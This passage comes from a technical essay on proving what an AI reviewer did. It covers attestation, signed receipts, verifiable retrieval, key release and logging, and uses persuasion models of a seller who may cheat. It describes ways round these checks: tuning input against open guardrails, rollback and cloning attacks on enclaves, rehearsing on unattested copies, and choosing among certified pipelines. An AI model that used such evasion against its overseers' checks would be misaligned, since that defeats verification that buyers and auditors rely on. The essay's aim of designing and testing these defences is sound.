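| Content-safety check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Answering the same prompts | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Answering the fact-check questions | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

The paper gives an average increase of 34%, which matches the mean of the first two rows, but the mean of all four rows is 30%. Each attestation adds about 98 milliseconds, and the user can check it in 5 milliseconds. The server costs 18.5 times as much per hour as an ordinary one that could run the agent, mainly because the enclave needs far more memory.

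The guardrails were much less reliable than the proofs. The content-safety guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of unsafe items, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. The fact checker, Loki, caught 81% of non-factual answers but cleared only 61% of factual ones. Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. The guardrail has to be open source, so a malicious developer can practise against it until false or harmful answers get through. A flaw in the wrapper might also let the unmeasured agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing only prompts, not executable code, as the secret input.

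Suppose our seller keeps its reviewer private, tells it to pass every product and proves that Loki checked each verdict. The reviewer then contributes no information, so the guardrail becomes the information structure. If Loki's error rates carried over to claims about products, it would clear 61% of the true passes and 19% of the false ones. A product with a cleared pass would have a 58% chance of being good, so the buyer would buy. But if the seller learned to word its files so that more than 26% of the false passes got through, the buyer would stop buying.

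### Signing each change to a request

A request often goes through several pieces of software before it reaches a model. A gateway might fill in default settings, insert a policy or rewrite the prompt. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes an extension to existing model services that records such changes. With this extension, an issuer signs a statement linking the user's request to the response.

The user chooses how strictly the signature binds the request. It can cover the whole request, everything except named fields, or only named fields. The last option also records which named fields were absent, so a gateway can't add one unnoticed. If a trusted intermediary rewrites the request, it signs a receipt containing hashes of the request before and after the change. The receipts form a chain from the user's original request to the one the service says it carried out. A similar chain can record changes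 to the response, such as a filter that removes personal details.

Earlier standards solve related problems. HTTP Message Signatures let a sender sign selected parts of a web message so that intermediaries can alter the rest, but they don't record the alterations. C2PA, a provenance standard for media files, tracks the history of an image or video rather than an exchange with a model. TEE attestation identifies the code that ran but doesn't by itself define how to represent requests, responses and changes to them.

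Guan lists what AEX doesn't prove:

- that the output is true
- that there were no hidden prompts, hidden retrieval or hidden policy systems
- which weights or hardware the service used
- that the user can see every intermediate version of an output
- that an accepted change to an output was correct, reasonable or minimal

AEX also does not replace TEE attestation or tests of a model's identity. A valid signature from a dishonest issuer shows only that the issuer signed. If our seller is the issuer, it can insert a steering note, declare no change and sign anyway. Guan points out that a TEE can act as the issuer, which is the version our buyer needs. The buyer could then read the program's source code to check that the program records every change. So far, Guan has tested a prototype only in a local simulation of a gateway, proxy and provider.

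### Proving what a search returned

Many pipelines search a collection of documents and give the model the best matches. Semantic search represents each passage as a vector, a list of numbers, and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. A seller who controls the search could drop an unfavourable match and claim that the search never found it.

*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama et al., 2026) rules this out with a zero-knowledge proof. The provider publishes a commitment to its search index in advance. For each query, it proves that the agreed algorithm returns exactly these results from that index, without revealing the rest of the index. For an index of 1 million vectors, the proof takes 0.8 seconds to produce and is 16.5 kilobytes long, and the client can check it in 40 milliseconds. For 100 million vectors, it takes 2.0 seconds to produce. *V3DB* (2026) describes a system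 that produces a proof only when someone challenges a result, which would suit a buyer who wants to check only disputed verdicts.

A proof of this kind can't show what the seller left out of the index. The seller can also hide a bad review that is in the index. The algorithm in *Atlas* moves through a graph from each vector to its listed neighbours, so it never reaches a vector that no other vector lists. Avramov and colleagues leave proving that the graph is well formed to other techniques.

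The measured program should write the query, because a search for praise of a product retrieves different documents from a search for its faults. The proof also starts from a query that is already a vector, so the builder needs another way to cover the conversion from text and the link between each vector and its passage. Avramov and colleagues suggest combining their proof with proofs of inference to cover a whole answer. If the pipeline already runs in a TEE, it is simpler for the measured program to hash the index and run the search itself.

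### Authenticating documents at their source

A document limits what the seller can do when someone else controls its contents. A testing laboratory can sign its reports, and the measured program can check the signature before the model reads a report. A favourable report is then in C(bad) only if the laboratory made a mistake. Suppose the laboratory approves every good product and 10% of bad ones, and the reviewer passes all approved products and no others. A passed product then has an 81% chance of being good, whatever the seller writes in the rest of the file.

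Most web pages have no signature that a reader can check later. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure web connections, lets a client confirm which server it has reached. But the client holds the same session keys as the server, so a seller acting as the client could forge a transcript afterwards. One solution is to have the measured program fetch the page itself. Jin and colleagues suggest certificate pinning, where the program accepts only a certificate or key specified in advance, to prove that it reached the genuine service. The program can then add a hash of the page to the receipt. In another design, the client and an independent notary each hold part of the session keys, so neither can forge a transcript alone.

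Both methods establish where a document came from, but not whether it is true. The website would deliver the glowing review unaltered even if the seller had posted it. The same limit applies when the outside source is an AI model. Jin and colleagues tested agents that called GPT-5.1 over the internet. Pinning could show that the genuine service replied, but the user would have to trust the provider about which model it ran.

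### True documents that the seller has selected

Even if every document is authentic and true, the seller may be free to choose among them. Suppose each product has 50 genuine customer reviews, all signed by the marketplace that collected them. Good products have 40 favourable reviews and bad products have 20. The AI reviewer reads ten of these and passes the product if at least seven are favourable. If the seller picks the ten, it can find ten favourable reviews for any product. Every product then passes, so the buyer's belief after a pass stays at 30%. Hashes, signatures and an attested model don't help, because the seller can supply ten genuine favourable reviews whether the product is good or bad.

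If the measured program instead draws the ten reviews at random from all 50, a good product passes about 90% of the time and a bad one about 3.6%, so the chance that a passed product is good rises to 91%. The reviews and the model are unchanged, but the program now chooses the documents instead of the seller. As with a model's random seed, the seller must not be able to choose the draw or repeat it until the result is favorable.

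Yang and colleagues balance the documents instead. A small classifier labels each retrieved document as supporting, opposing or neutral, and the system gives the model two supporting, two opposing and one neutral, with an instruction to weigh both sides. At the highest share of one-sided documents, this moved the stance score from +0.373 to +0.024 in one direction and from −0.325 to +0.019 in the other. The instruction alone left scores of +0.256 and −0.291, so most of the correction came from balancing the documents.

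Balancing makes sense for contested questions, but it would be a mistake for our reviewer. A good product with 40 favourable reviews out of 50 and a bad one with 20 would both end up with two reviews on each side, which removes the difference the buyer wants to know about. Balancing also needs enough opposing documents in the collection to fill the quota. If there are too few, the system adds whatever ranks next.

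A random draw has a similar weakness if the seller supplies the collection, since the seller can delete 25 unfavourable reviews from a bad product's file before the draw. That would leave 20 favourable reviews out of 25, the same proportion as for a good product. The full list therefore has to come from somebody else. The marketplace could sign it, or at least the number of reviews, so that the program can refuse a file with fewer than 50.

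## Fixing the pipeline before the sender learns the facts

When the file is complete and authenticated, the seller can't choose what the reviewer reads but may still be able to choose the reviewer. An attestation identifies the pipeline that ran, but it commits the seller only if the seller couldn't have run a different one after learning whether the product was good.

### Two certified reviewers

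Suppose the seller holds two certified pipelines, A and B. Of every 100 products, 30 are good and 70 are bad. Each pipeline passes all the good products and 30 of the bad ones, so each is a 3/7 reviewer, but they miss different faults. Of the 70 bad products, 30 have weak batteries, 30 have cracked casings and 10 have some other fault. A misses only weak batteries, and B misses only cracked casings.

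If the seller sends every product to A, or every product to B, 60 pass and half of them are good. But a seller usually knows what is wrong with its own product, so it can send those with weak batteries to A and those with cracked casings to B. Then 60 of the 70 bad products pass, along with the 30 good ones. The chance that a passed product is good falls from 50% to 33%, and a buyer who understands what the seller is doing stops buying.

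Every certificate, hash and signature here is genuine. A's certificate gives its pass rate on bad products in general, but the seller sends A only the bad products that A will miss. The seller runs just one pipeline on each product, so a rule against repeated runs wouldn't help.

The damage depends on how far the two pipelines' mistakes overlap:

| Bad products that A and B pass | Share of bad products the seller can get passed | Chance of good after a pass |
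|---|---|---|
| The same ones | 42.9% | 50.0% |
| Overlapping only by chance | 67.3% | 38.9% |
| No overlap | 85.7% | 33.3% |

A certifier can measure this by running both pipelines on the same bad test products and finding the share that pass at least one. If the seller is free to choose between the pipelines, that combined rate must stay below 3/7. If no bad product passes both, each pipeline could pass at most 21.4% of bad products.

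### What the choice of reviewer reveals

A receipt includes the pipeline's hash, so the buyer may be able to see which reviewer the seller picked and draw conclusions from the choice. *Informed Information Design* (Koessler and Skreta, 2023) studies this situation as a game in which the sender learns the state and then chooses an information structure, and the receiver sees the choice before acting on the result. In a summary of an earlier version, Koessler and Skreta (2021) give the example of a drug company that knows of side effects and designs a trial that focuses elsewhere. Consumers could infer from the design that the side effects exist.

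The same reasoning can help our buyer. Suppose the buyer expects the seller to use A. A seller with a good product gains nothing by switching to B, because the product passes A. Only a seller whose product fails A would gain from switching, and every product that fails A is bad. The buyer should therefore refuse a product with a pass from B. The seller then has no reason to use B, so it uses A and sells 60 products, just as it would if it had committed to A in advance.

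Koessler and Skreta prove a general version of this. If there is one receiver with two possible actions, and the sender always wants the same action, the full-commitment outcome is still an equilibrium when the sender chooses after learning the facts, but it is one of many. In their version of the courtroom example, there is also an equilibrium with no convictions when guilt is unlikely enough, because the judge may treat any unexpected investigation as a sign of innocence. They narrow the range by allowing the receiver to attribute a switch only to senders who would gain from it. For our seller, any number of sales from 30 to 60 is still possible.

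Choosing late can also hurt the sender. In another of Koessler and Skreta's examples, one defendant in six is guilty, and the judge imposes 20 years if the chance of guilt is at least 1/3 and 30 years if it is at least 2/3. A prosecutor who commits in advance can average 10 years per defendant. But a prosecutor who already knows the defendant is guilty would rather prove it and get 30 years than settle for 20. Among the outcomes that such a prosecutor would not reject, the best average is 7.5 years. A seller whose buyers place larger orders when they are more confident could face the same problem.

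These results assume that the sender can't tamper with the structure's inputs or outputs, and that the receiver sees which structure the sender chose. A buyer whose software displays only "certified" can't tell A from B and so can't penalise a switch. A buyer who sees the hash still needs to know which pipeline to expect.

### Devices that bind in advance

The seller can create that expectation by announcing one measurement per task, such as "pipeline A reviews everything in next year's catalogue". The buyer's software then rejects any report with a different measurement. Ideally the seller makes the announcement before learning the facts, not just before issuing the report. If the seller already knows its products, a single announcement for the whole catalogue still prevents it from using A for one product and B for the next. The seller can get around this restriction by replacing the announcement,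 giving different buyers different announcements, or defining tasks so narrowly that each product gets its own pipeline.

For a single product that the seller already knows, someone else can choose between A and B. If the buyer tosses a coin to choose after receiving the file, a product with a weak battery or a cracked casing has a 50% chance of passing. On average, 30 of every 70 bad products pass, and the buyer's belief after a pass is 50% again. This works only if the seller can't withdraw the product and ask for another toss.

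An **append-only log** of permitted versions makes replacements visible. The log's operator adds each new version to a list and signs a hash that depends on every entry so far. Anyone who kept an earlier hash can check that the current list still contains all the old entries, so the seller can't quietly remove or backdate one. The seller can still add B today, and if the log permits A and B at the same time, can choose between them as before. The buyer should therefore insist that only one version is in force for each task. The operator can also cheat by showing different lists to different readers, who will notice only if they compare their lists.

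A **delay before a new version counts** makes a late switch less useful. Suppose the buyer's software accepts a version only after it has been in the log for 30 days. A seller who discovers a cracked casing today and adds B to the log can't use it until next month, which may be too late for the sale.

A patient seller can get around the delay. If B is due to replace A on 1 June, the seller can submit its products with weak batteries in May and hold back those with cracked casings until June. Sixty of the 70 bad products then pass, as they did without the delay. The certifier can prevent this by testing each new version alongside the old one and limiting their combined pass rate.

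Delays also hold up security fixes. A sensible compromise is to delay additions but let withdrawals take effect at once, because withdrawing A leaves the seller with no reviewer rather than a more convenient one. Anyone who can approve an urgent addition can still bypass the delay.

### Releasing a key to only one pipeline

**Attestation-gated key release** can stop B from producing an acceptable receipt. In the receipts described earlier, each TEE generated its own signing key. A builder could instead create one signing key for the task and give it to a key broker, a service that sends the key only to a machine whose evidence shows that it is running pipeline A. The buyer accepts only receipts signed with that key, so it would reject a pass from B.

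Companies have built this mechanism for the keys that decrypt a model's weights. A current example is the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the confidential computing company OPAQUE. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* explains that a model's builder ships encrypted weights to a customer and sets the conditions for decrypting them. The broker issues a single-use challenge for each launch, so the customer can't reuse old evidence. It releases the key only if the new evidence meets the builder's conditions.

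OPAQUE reports running this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers. The public demonstration provides much weaker support because it runs the broker and the customer's program in one ordinary Python process with synthetic evidence, and its 91 tests skip cryptographic verification of the GPU.

The manifest protects the builder's weights from the customer. It wouldn't bind our seller, who could run another model, so the builder would need to apply the same check to the signing key.

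Whoever controls the broker's policy can undo the arrangement. With OPAQUE's standard, the model's builder can withdraw access later. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a similar system in which the model's provider keeps the policy, which makes sense when the provider is guarding its property. A seller who kept the policy, however, could approve B after finding a cracked casing. The certifier or the buyer should therefore hold the policy, or the builder should write it into the broker's measured program. Anyone who stole the signing key could also bypass the broker.

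The broker also needs a measurement specific enough to distinguish A from B. In Confidential AI's system, the hardware's evidence covers a whole server at launch but not the programs that start on it later, so two programs on one server have the same attestation. If the broker had relied on that alone, either program could have fetched the other's secrets. The company gave each program its own identity, and a program that starts with different arguments gets no key. This matters for our reviewer if the seller passes the system prompt as an argument.

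### Putting the whole deal inside the TEE

All these devices restrict the seller's choice of reviewer. A TEE can do more when it also controls what happens after the review. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) suggested that trusted hardware and cryptography might help with commitment problems, and *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models a case where hardware helps.

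An inventor has to reveal an idea to sell it, but an investor who has seen the idea may no longer have a reason to pay. Suppose an invention is worth $500,000 with the investor's backing, and the inventor could earn $200,000 without it. If the investor can take whatever the inventor reveals, the inventor reveals nothing and earns $200,000.

Both parties first hand their decisions to AI agents that run inside a TEE. The investor gives its agent a budget, and the inventor gives its agent the invention. The agents examine the invention and negotiate a price. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either declines, the program deletes the session.

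The agents split the $300,000 gain from the deal equally, so the inventor receives $350,000 and the investor gains $150,000. In general, an inventor who could earn a fraction a of the invention's value without the investor receives (1 + a)/2 of that value. Stephenson and colleagues prove that, with loyal agents and sufficiently secure hardware, full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium outcome.

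The TEE works as a commitment device here because the investor agrees to the program before seeing the invention. Once its agent has seen the invention, the investor can't step in and refuse to pay, and the program won't release the invention without payment.

Our buyer and seller could copy part of this design. The buyer would deposit the price, and a measured program would run A on the product file and pay the seller only if the file passed. The seller already knows the product, though, so the buyer would still have to insist on A before making the deposit. A TEE can release a design or a payment that software controls, but it can't deliver a physical product.

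The model also limits how much an inventor can safely reveal. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting a valuable secret among TEEs from several providers, so that stealing it would require a minimum number of them to collude. The secret is safe if the colluders' expected gain is no greater than their expected penalty. If the invention is too valuable for the penalty to deter theft, the inventor reveals only part of it.

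The agents can also make mistakes. The budget limits how much the investor's agent can overpay, and the inventor's agent can reject an offer that is too low. In one illustration, the price is 60% of the invention's value and the most valuable invention is worth 1. The investor's expected gain disappears when the error magnitude reaches 0.4 without a budget cap, or 0.6 with one. Stephenson and colleagues assume here that errors don't grow with the invention's complexity, but acknowledge that they might.

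The investor can also exploit the budget as a commitment. An agent with only $250,000 can't pay $350,000, but $250,000 is still more than the $200,000 the inventor could get alone. Stephenson and colleagues reply that the inventor could respond by offering only part of the invention.

### When a studied protocol may not bind

A buyer who can't control the seller's choices might instead study the seller's past verdicts. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, examine when this is enough. In their model, an installed rule generates each recommendation with a known probability, and otherwise the sender chooses it. The receiver can't tell which happened. Before the system goes live, a trusted certifier publishes a sample of recommendations with the true states.

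The receiver doesn't need to separate the rule from the sender's interventions, because the sample reflects both. Take the earlier seller who overrides the 3/7 reviewer in one case out of ten. A test of the reviewer alone would show it passing about 43% of bad products, but a certified sample of the seller's actual reports would show about 49% passing, so the buyer would know not to rely on a pass.

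The system goes live only if the sample passes a test. The test requires that following any recommendation that might appear be better for the receiver than every alternative, by a chosen margin. If the sample fails, the receiver acts without a recommendation. Zhang and Li prove that after any passing sample, there is an equilibrium in which the receiver follows the recommendations and the sender has no reason to deviate when free to choose.

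In their numerical example, two protocols are equally likely. One recommends the right action 85% of the time and the other 35%. If the two states are also equally likely, a sample of ten passes the test when at least seven recommendations are right. The better protocol would pass about 95% of the time and the worse one about 2.6%.

However, the theorem assumes that the sender can't influence the sample and that the same protocol is used before and after the system goes live. Zhang and Li also assume the protocol is already installed and don't explain why a sender would choose it. A seller who lets the certifier sample A and then uses B for products with cracked casings violates the assumption that the protocol stays the same. A larger sample would only measure A more precisely, so the buyer still has to check that each new receipt contains A's hash.

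## Accounting for repeated runs and withheld outputs

Suppose the buyer checks that every receipt contains A's hash, so the seller can't switch to B. The seller can still run A on the same file several times and show the buyer only a passing result.

### How hidden runs weaken a pass

Suppose the reviewer passes every good product and decides on bad ones at random, passing each with probability 3/7 on every run. A bad product fails all n runs with probability (4/7)ⁿ, so the chance that a product with a pass is good is

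0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × [1 − (4/7)ⁿ])

| Runs per product | Bad products with a pass to show, per 100 products | Chance of good after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 47.1 | 38.9% |
| 3 | 56.9 | 34.5% |
| 5 | 65.7 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 69.7 | 30.1% |

After ten runs, the buyer is almost back to the 30% they started with. At a tenth of a cent per run, those runs would cost the seller one cent per product.

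A stricter reviewer only increases the number of runs the seller needs. If the reviewer passes bad products at random 1% of the time, the seller needs 56 runs to push the share of bad products that can show a pass above 3/7. Repeated runs are useless to the seller only if the reviewer never passes a bad product.

A buyer who knows the number of runs can allow for it. If the seller always makes three, a reviewer that passes 17% of bad products per run gives 43% of them at least one pass, which restores the buyer's 50% belief. But if the seller secretly makes ten runs with this reviewer, the belief drops to about 34%, and if it makes only one, it sells 42 products instead of 60.

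These figures assume that each run's verdict is independent of the others. A reviewer that judges by the description's fluency will return the same verdict each time it reads the same file, so the seller gains nothing by repeating the run. Most real reviewers probably fall between these two cases, with some bad products close enough to passing that a rerun can help. A certifier can measure this by running the reviewer ten times on each bad test file and counting the files that pass at least once.

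### Knowing the odds but not the count

Arieli and Stewart study the case where a buyer knows roughly how often sellers can make extra runs, but not how many this seller made. Their sender can't fake results, but it runs all its tests in private and shows only the results it likes. They prove that there is still an equilibrium in which the sender does as well as with full commitment, provided that the sender can always run at least one test and the receiver has a "punishing" response that the sender never prefers to the responses it would get under commitment. If the seller wants every sale, refusing to buy is such a response.

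In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and the receiver adopts it if the chance of high quality is at least 75%. With full commitment, the best test passes all high-quality products and a third of low-quality ones, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 75%. If the number of tests is random instead, there is a probability r after each test that the sender can't run another. With r = 0.5, half of senders can run only one test, a quarter can run two, and so on. Under Arieli and Stewart's formula, the test then passes r / (r + 2), or 20%, of low-quality products. The sender repeats the test as often as possible and shows one pass if it gets any.

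| Tests the sender can run | Share of senders | Low-quality products with at least one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 48.8% |
| 4 or more | 12.5% | 65.9% |
| Average | | 33.3% |

Taken at face value, a single pass from this test would mean an 83% chance of high quality. Because some senders needed several attempts, the receiver lowers that estimate to 75% and adopts the product. Across all senders, adoption is the same as under full commitment. With the same odds, our seller would need a reviewer that passes 27.3% of bad products per run to sell 60 products on average.

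The result is less robust if some sellers can't run the reviewer at all. Arieli and Stewart show that when full commitment never leads the buyer to refuse a good product, as in our example, even a tiny chance that the seller has no test rules out the full-commitment payoff. If 5% of sellers can't run the reviewer, their good products go unsold, and average sales can't exceed 57.

### A public first test and private later ones

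Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, start with a partly committed sender. The sender announces a first test and runs it in public, then may run more tests in private and disclose whichever results it likes. Only the sender knows its capacity, meaning how many tests it can run. Their motivating example is drug companies, which must register some trials in advance but can run others after approval.

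The public first test solves our seller's problem. If the seller uses the 3/7 reviewer in public, a fail proves that the product is bad, and no later pass can change that. A pass is enough to make the sale, so the seller has no reason to run another test. The seller can therefore sell 60 products in some equilibrium, whatever the buyer believes about its capacity.

The result changes if the buyer can choose how many units to order. In the paper's main example, the receiver chooses 0, 2 or 3, and the sender's payoff equals that number. Suppose our buyer orders two units of a product when its chance of being good is at least 1/3, and three when it is at least 2/3. With full commitment, the seller's best reviewer passes all 30 good products and 60 of the 70 bad ones. A passed product then has a 1/3 chance of being good, so the buyer orders two units of each, or 180 in total.

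Suppose half of sellers can secretly run one more test that shows for certain whether a product is good. They would run it on every passed product and disclose only the good results, because a good result raises the buyer's order from two units to three. Of the products with only a public pass, 15 would then be good, all from sellers without the second test, and 60 would be bad. Each would have a 20% chance of being good, so the buyer would order none of them.

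Dai and colleagues' formula for the seller's best equilibrium gives 157.5 units in this example. Revealing every product's quality would sell 90, so the seller loses a quarter of the extra sales that commitment would bring over full disclosure. In other versions of the example, the seller loses nearly all of them.

Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender couldn't gain by revealing any state that is possible under that belief. The 1/3 belief isn't credible, because a seller with a good product would rather prove its quality. The 50% belief of our original buyer is credible, because proof wouldn't increase sales. In settings where the sender always wants a higher action and better states justify higher actions, they prove that the sender can still get the full-commitment payoff under every kind of uncertainty about capacity if and only if the best commitment test produces only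 credible beliefs. Otherwise, under some kinds of uncertainty, every equilibrium falls short of that payoff.

The proof compares senders with different capacities. A sender with one extra test can copy a sender without it, then use the spare test to reveal the state whenever that helps, so each extra test must raise the sender's payoff. If many capacities are possible, these gains would add up to more than the highest payoff any sender could get, so the full-commitment payoff can't be an equilibrium payoff.

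If the receiver knows the sender's capacity exactly, the problem disappears. For example, if the buyer knows that the seller can make exactly three extra runs, the seller can use all three on a test that returns the same word for every product and show the buyer the receipts. The buyer then knows that the seller is hiding nothing, and the seller gets its full-commitment payoff in every equilibrium. Knowing an upper limit isn't enough if some sellers can't reach it. In the example with quantities, the buyer knows that nobody can run more than one extra test, but a seller who can't run any extra tests has no way to prove that.

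If the buyer is nearly certain of the seller's capacity, there is also an equilibrium close to the full-commitment payoff. But if the buyer can't rule out any number of extra tests, there is another equilibrium in which the seller reveals the state from the start, because the buyer would always suspect one more hidden result. The buyer in our original example would then buy only the 30 good products, which is much better for the buyer than buying 60. In a January version of the paper, Dai and colleagues add that their results on the sender's average payoff still hold if the sender knows its capacity before choosing the first test. This is probably the usual case for a seller that owns its servers.

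### Why the two results differ

Both papers cover the example with quantities because the sender's payoff there depends only on what the receiver does, which economists call transparent motives. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem also covers senders who care about the state, while Dai and colleagues assume transparent motives throughout. But in the example, the sender gets the full-commitment payoff under one theorem and cannot get it under the other.

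They disagree because they use different equilibrium concepts. Arieli and Stewart's main result uses weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which allows the receiver to believe anything after an unexpected disclosure. The buyer could treat a product as bad even after unexpected proof that it is good, so the seller would have no reason to produce the proof. Dai and colleagues require beliefs to respect the evidence, so proof of a good product has to raise the order to three units.

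In their revised paper, Arieli and Stewart show that if beliefs must be consistent with the evidence, their own result needs an extra condition. For transparent motives, this condition amounts to Dai and colleagues' credibility requirement. The two papers then agree about both the buyer who orders in quantities and the buyer who only says yes or no.

Ignoring a proof seems unreasonable, which favours Dai and colleagues' approach, but an AI reviewer's verdict always leaves some doubt. Arieli and Stewart point out that if every test leaves at least a little doubt about each state, requiring beliefs to respect the evidence doesn't change their result. A buyer who gets an unexpected pass from a 99.9% accurate reviewer could reasonably suspect that the seller ran the reviewer thousands of times.

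In either model, the buyer has to know how likely each capacity is, and a seller has little reason to be honest about that. A system in which the buyer knows the number of runs would be safer.

### Limiting each product to one run

A random nonce from the buyer stops the seller from reusing an old pass, but the seller can run the program ten times with the same nonce. To prevent this, the program has to keep a record of the products it has reviewed and reject any repeats.

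A TEE loses its working memory when it restarts, so the program has to save its list on the host's disk. It seals the list by encrypting it with a key that the hardware protects. The seller can't edit a sealed list but can mount a rollback attack by keeping yesterday's copy, restarting the program and feeding it that copy. The program then has no record of today's fail and reviews the product again.

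The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a hardware number that can only go up. The program raises the counter at each run and seals the new value with its list. If the program restarts with an old list, the values won't match and it stops. According to *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025), this isn't enough if the program can move to another machine but the counter can't. Many builders won't have a counter to use. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) notes that commercial TEEs rarely offer them.

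The seller can also run two copies of the program at once. A program that checks its counter only when it restarts won't detect a copy running beside it. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 applications for Intel SGX and found 14 open to cloning, including three that used monotonic counters against rollback. SGX doesn't limit how many copies of a program can run on a machine, can't tell them apart and lets all of them open the same sealed data. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker can use cloning or rollback to get around a password manager's limit on guesses. A seller could get around a limit of one review per product in the same way.

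Briongos and colleagues' tool, CloneBuster, detects copies by the traces they leave in the processor's cache. It scores up to 0.99 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But it detects only copies on the same machine, so our seller could evade it by renting a second machine. The study covers only SGX, so a builder using TDX or SEV-SNP would have to check separately how those systems handle copies.

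Briongos and colleagues conclude that a complete defence needs a trusted third party, which can be a single party or a group of machines. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) cites several systems built to prevent rollback, including ROTE and Nimble. For our reviewer, the certifier or the buyer could run a service that issues one signed permit per product, and the program would not start a review without one. The service could instead give every seller exactly three permits. The buyer would then know the seller's capacity, as Dai and colleagues' result requires.

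Permits limit repeated runs only if each product appears once on the list of products. A seller can open a second account, or use a sister company, and register the same product again under another name. Ten registrations allow ten runs again, which returns the belief to 30.1%. The service therefore needs an identifier that the seller can't invent, such as a serial number that the buyer can check on delivery.

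### Fixing the seed in advance

The number of runs matters less if repeated runs must give the same verdict. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that makes sampling repeatable by fixing the random seed and recording it in the receipt. Its developers ran 1,000 prompts on two separate H100 machines, and every output matched exactly across 10,000 runs. Ordinary serving software may not be this repeatable. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) warns that vLLM, which is widely used, can give different outputs with the same seed because it processes requests in batches.

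EigenAI's users can vary the seed, though, so our seller could try ten seeds and show the buyer a valid receipt for one that gives a pass.

The seed therefore has to come from a source that nobody can predict or control. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) describes an experiment that assigned prompt formats using 16 random bits from the NIST Randomness Beacon, a United States government service that publishes random numbers. The researchers specified in a sealed record which future number they would use, before the service published it. Anyone can recompute the assignment and check that the researchers didn't redraw it.

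A seller could do the same by depositing the product file with the certifier on Monday and naming a beacon number due on Tuesday. The program would compute the seed from that number and the product's serial number. An auditor with the weights could later check the run by replaying it. *DiFR* (2025) reports that replaying a run with shared randomness detects even subtle misconfigurations, though its developers hadn't tested it on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation.

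The seller can still get new verdicts by changing the file. Even moving a comma changes the text the model reads, which may be enough for a borderline product to pass. Ten versions of a file could be as useful to the seller as ten runs, so the certifier should accept only one file per product, and only before the beacon publishes its number.

Rehearsal is harder to prevent. The seller has the weights, so it can run an unattested copy of the reviewer on as many versions of the file as it likes, then deposit the version that does best. The attested program still runs only once, with a valid nonce, permit and seed. If the reviewer decides at random, an unpredictable seed limits the damage, because the seller learns only how likely each version is to pass. With a deterministic reviewer, the seller learns the verdict itself. The certifier then has to treat rehearsal as a form of context steering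 and measure how many bad products pass when the seller can rehearse.

### Logging every run

The builder can make extra runs visible instead of preventing them. The program sends each run to a public log and releases the verdict only after the log's operator has signed the entry. A buyer who looks up a product can then see, for example, that the reviewer failed it four times before passing it. If the program showed the verdict first, the seller could cut the connection after a fail and keep that run out of the log.

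Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, address a similar problem in billing. When an AI agent makes many calls to a model through a broker, the broker can count one genuine receipt twice and leave another out. Checking each receipt separately wouldn't reveal this. Their system, TokenProv, has the broker and the model provider both sign a record whenever a call passes between them. An auditor then requires exactly one receipt for each accepted call. If the broker omits a call, the provider can submit its own copy of the record.

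TokenProv adds 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request. In tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 dishonest queries, even though their signatures were valid. But Du and colleagues' guarantee covers only calls that appear in the evidence. Their system catches an omitted call because someone other than the broker keeps a record of it. If our seller owns the agent, the broker and the model server, nobody else has a record to submit. The log therefore works only if the measured program can't produce a verdict without an independent operator's signature.

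A log also has the same problems with second accounts and rehearsal, because it can't link two names for one product or record runs made outside the attested program. A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee a complete record either. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials that had to report results to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019. Only about 41% of them met the one-year deadline.

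### Publishing only the totals

A seller that doesn't want competitors to see which of its products failed could publish only the totals, such as "the reviewer assessed 100 products and passed 60". If the seller reran the review of each failed product up to twice, about 87 products would pass, and a buyer who expected 60 would notice. The total has to count products, because a total of runs wouldn't show how many were repeats on the same product.

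*Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) analyses the effect of such totals. The receiver sees how often the sender uses each message but not how the sender assigns messages to cases. The sender can therefore tamper with its reports as long as the totals stay the same. Lin and Liu call a reporting policy credible if no such tampering would benefit the sender.

If the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, every policy is credible. Our seller earns the same from every sale, so it gains nothing by swapping a passed product for a failed one. Fixing the total at 60 passes is enough to support all 60 sales, even if the buyer can't observe how the seller reached its verdicts.

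Lin and Liu's counterexample is a used-car dealer with the same share of good products and the same kind of buyer as our seller. The dealer earns 2 from any sale, values an unsold good car at 1, and values an unsold bad car at nothing. With full commitment, the dealer would also use the 3/7 rule and earn 120 from every 100 cars.

If the buyer sees only the totals, the dealer can fail all 30 good cars and pass 60 bad ones. The totals are still 60 passes and 40 fails, but the dealer earns 120 from sales and keeps good cars worth 30. A buyer who anticipates getting only bad cars won't buy, and Lin and Liu show that no other policy sells any cars either. If some message led to a sale, the dealer would gain by swapping good cars that carry it for bad cars that don't. The same argument applies however little the unsold good cars are worth, so our seller's result would fail if the seller could get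 even slightly more for its unsold good products elsewhere.

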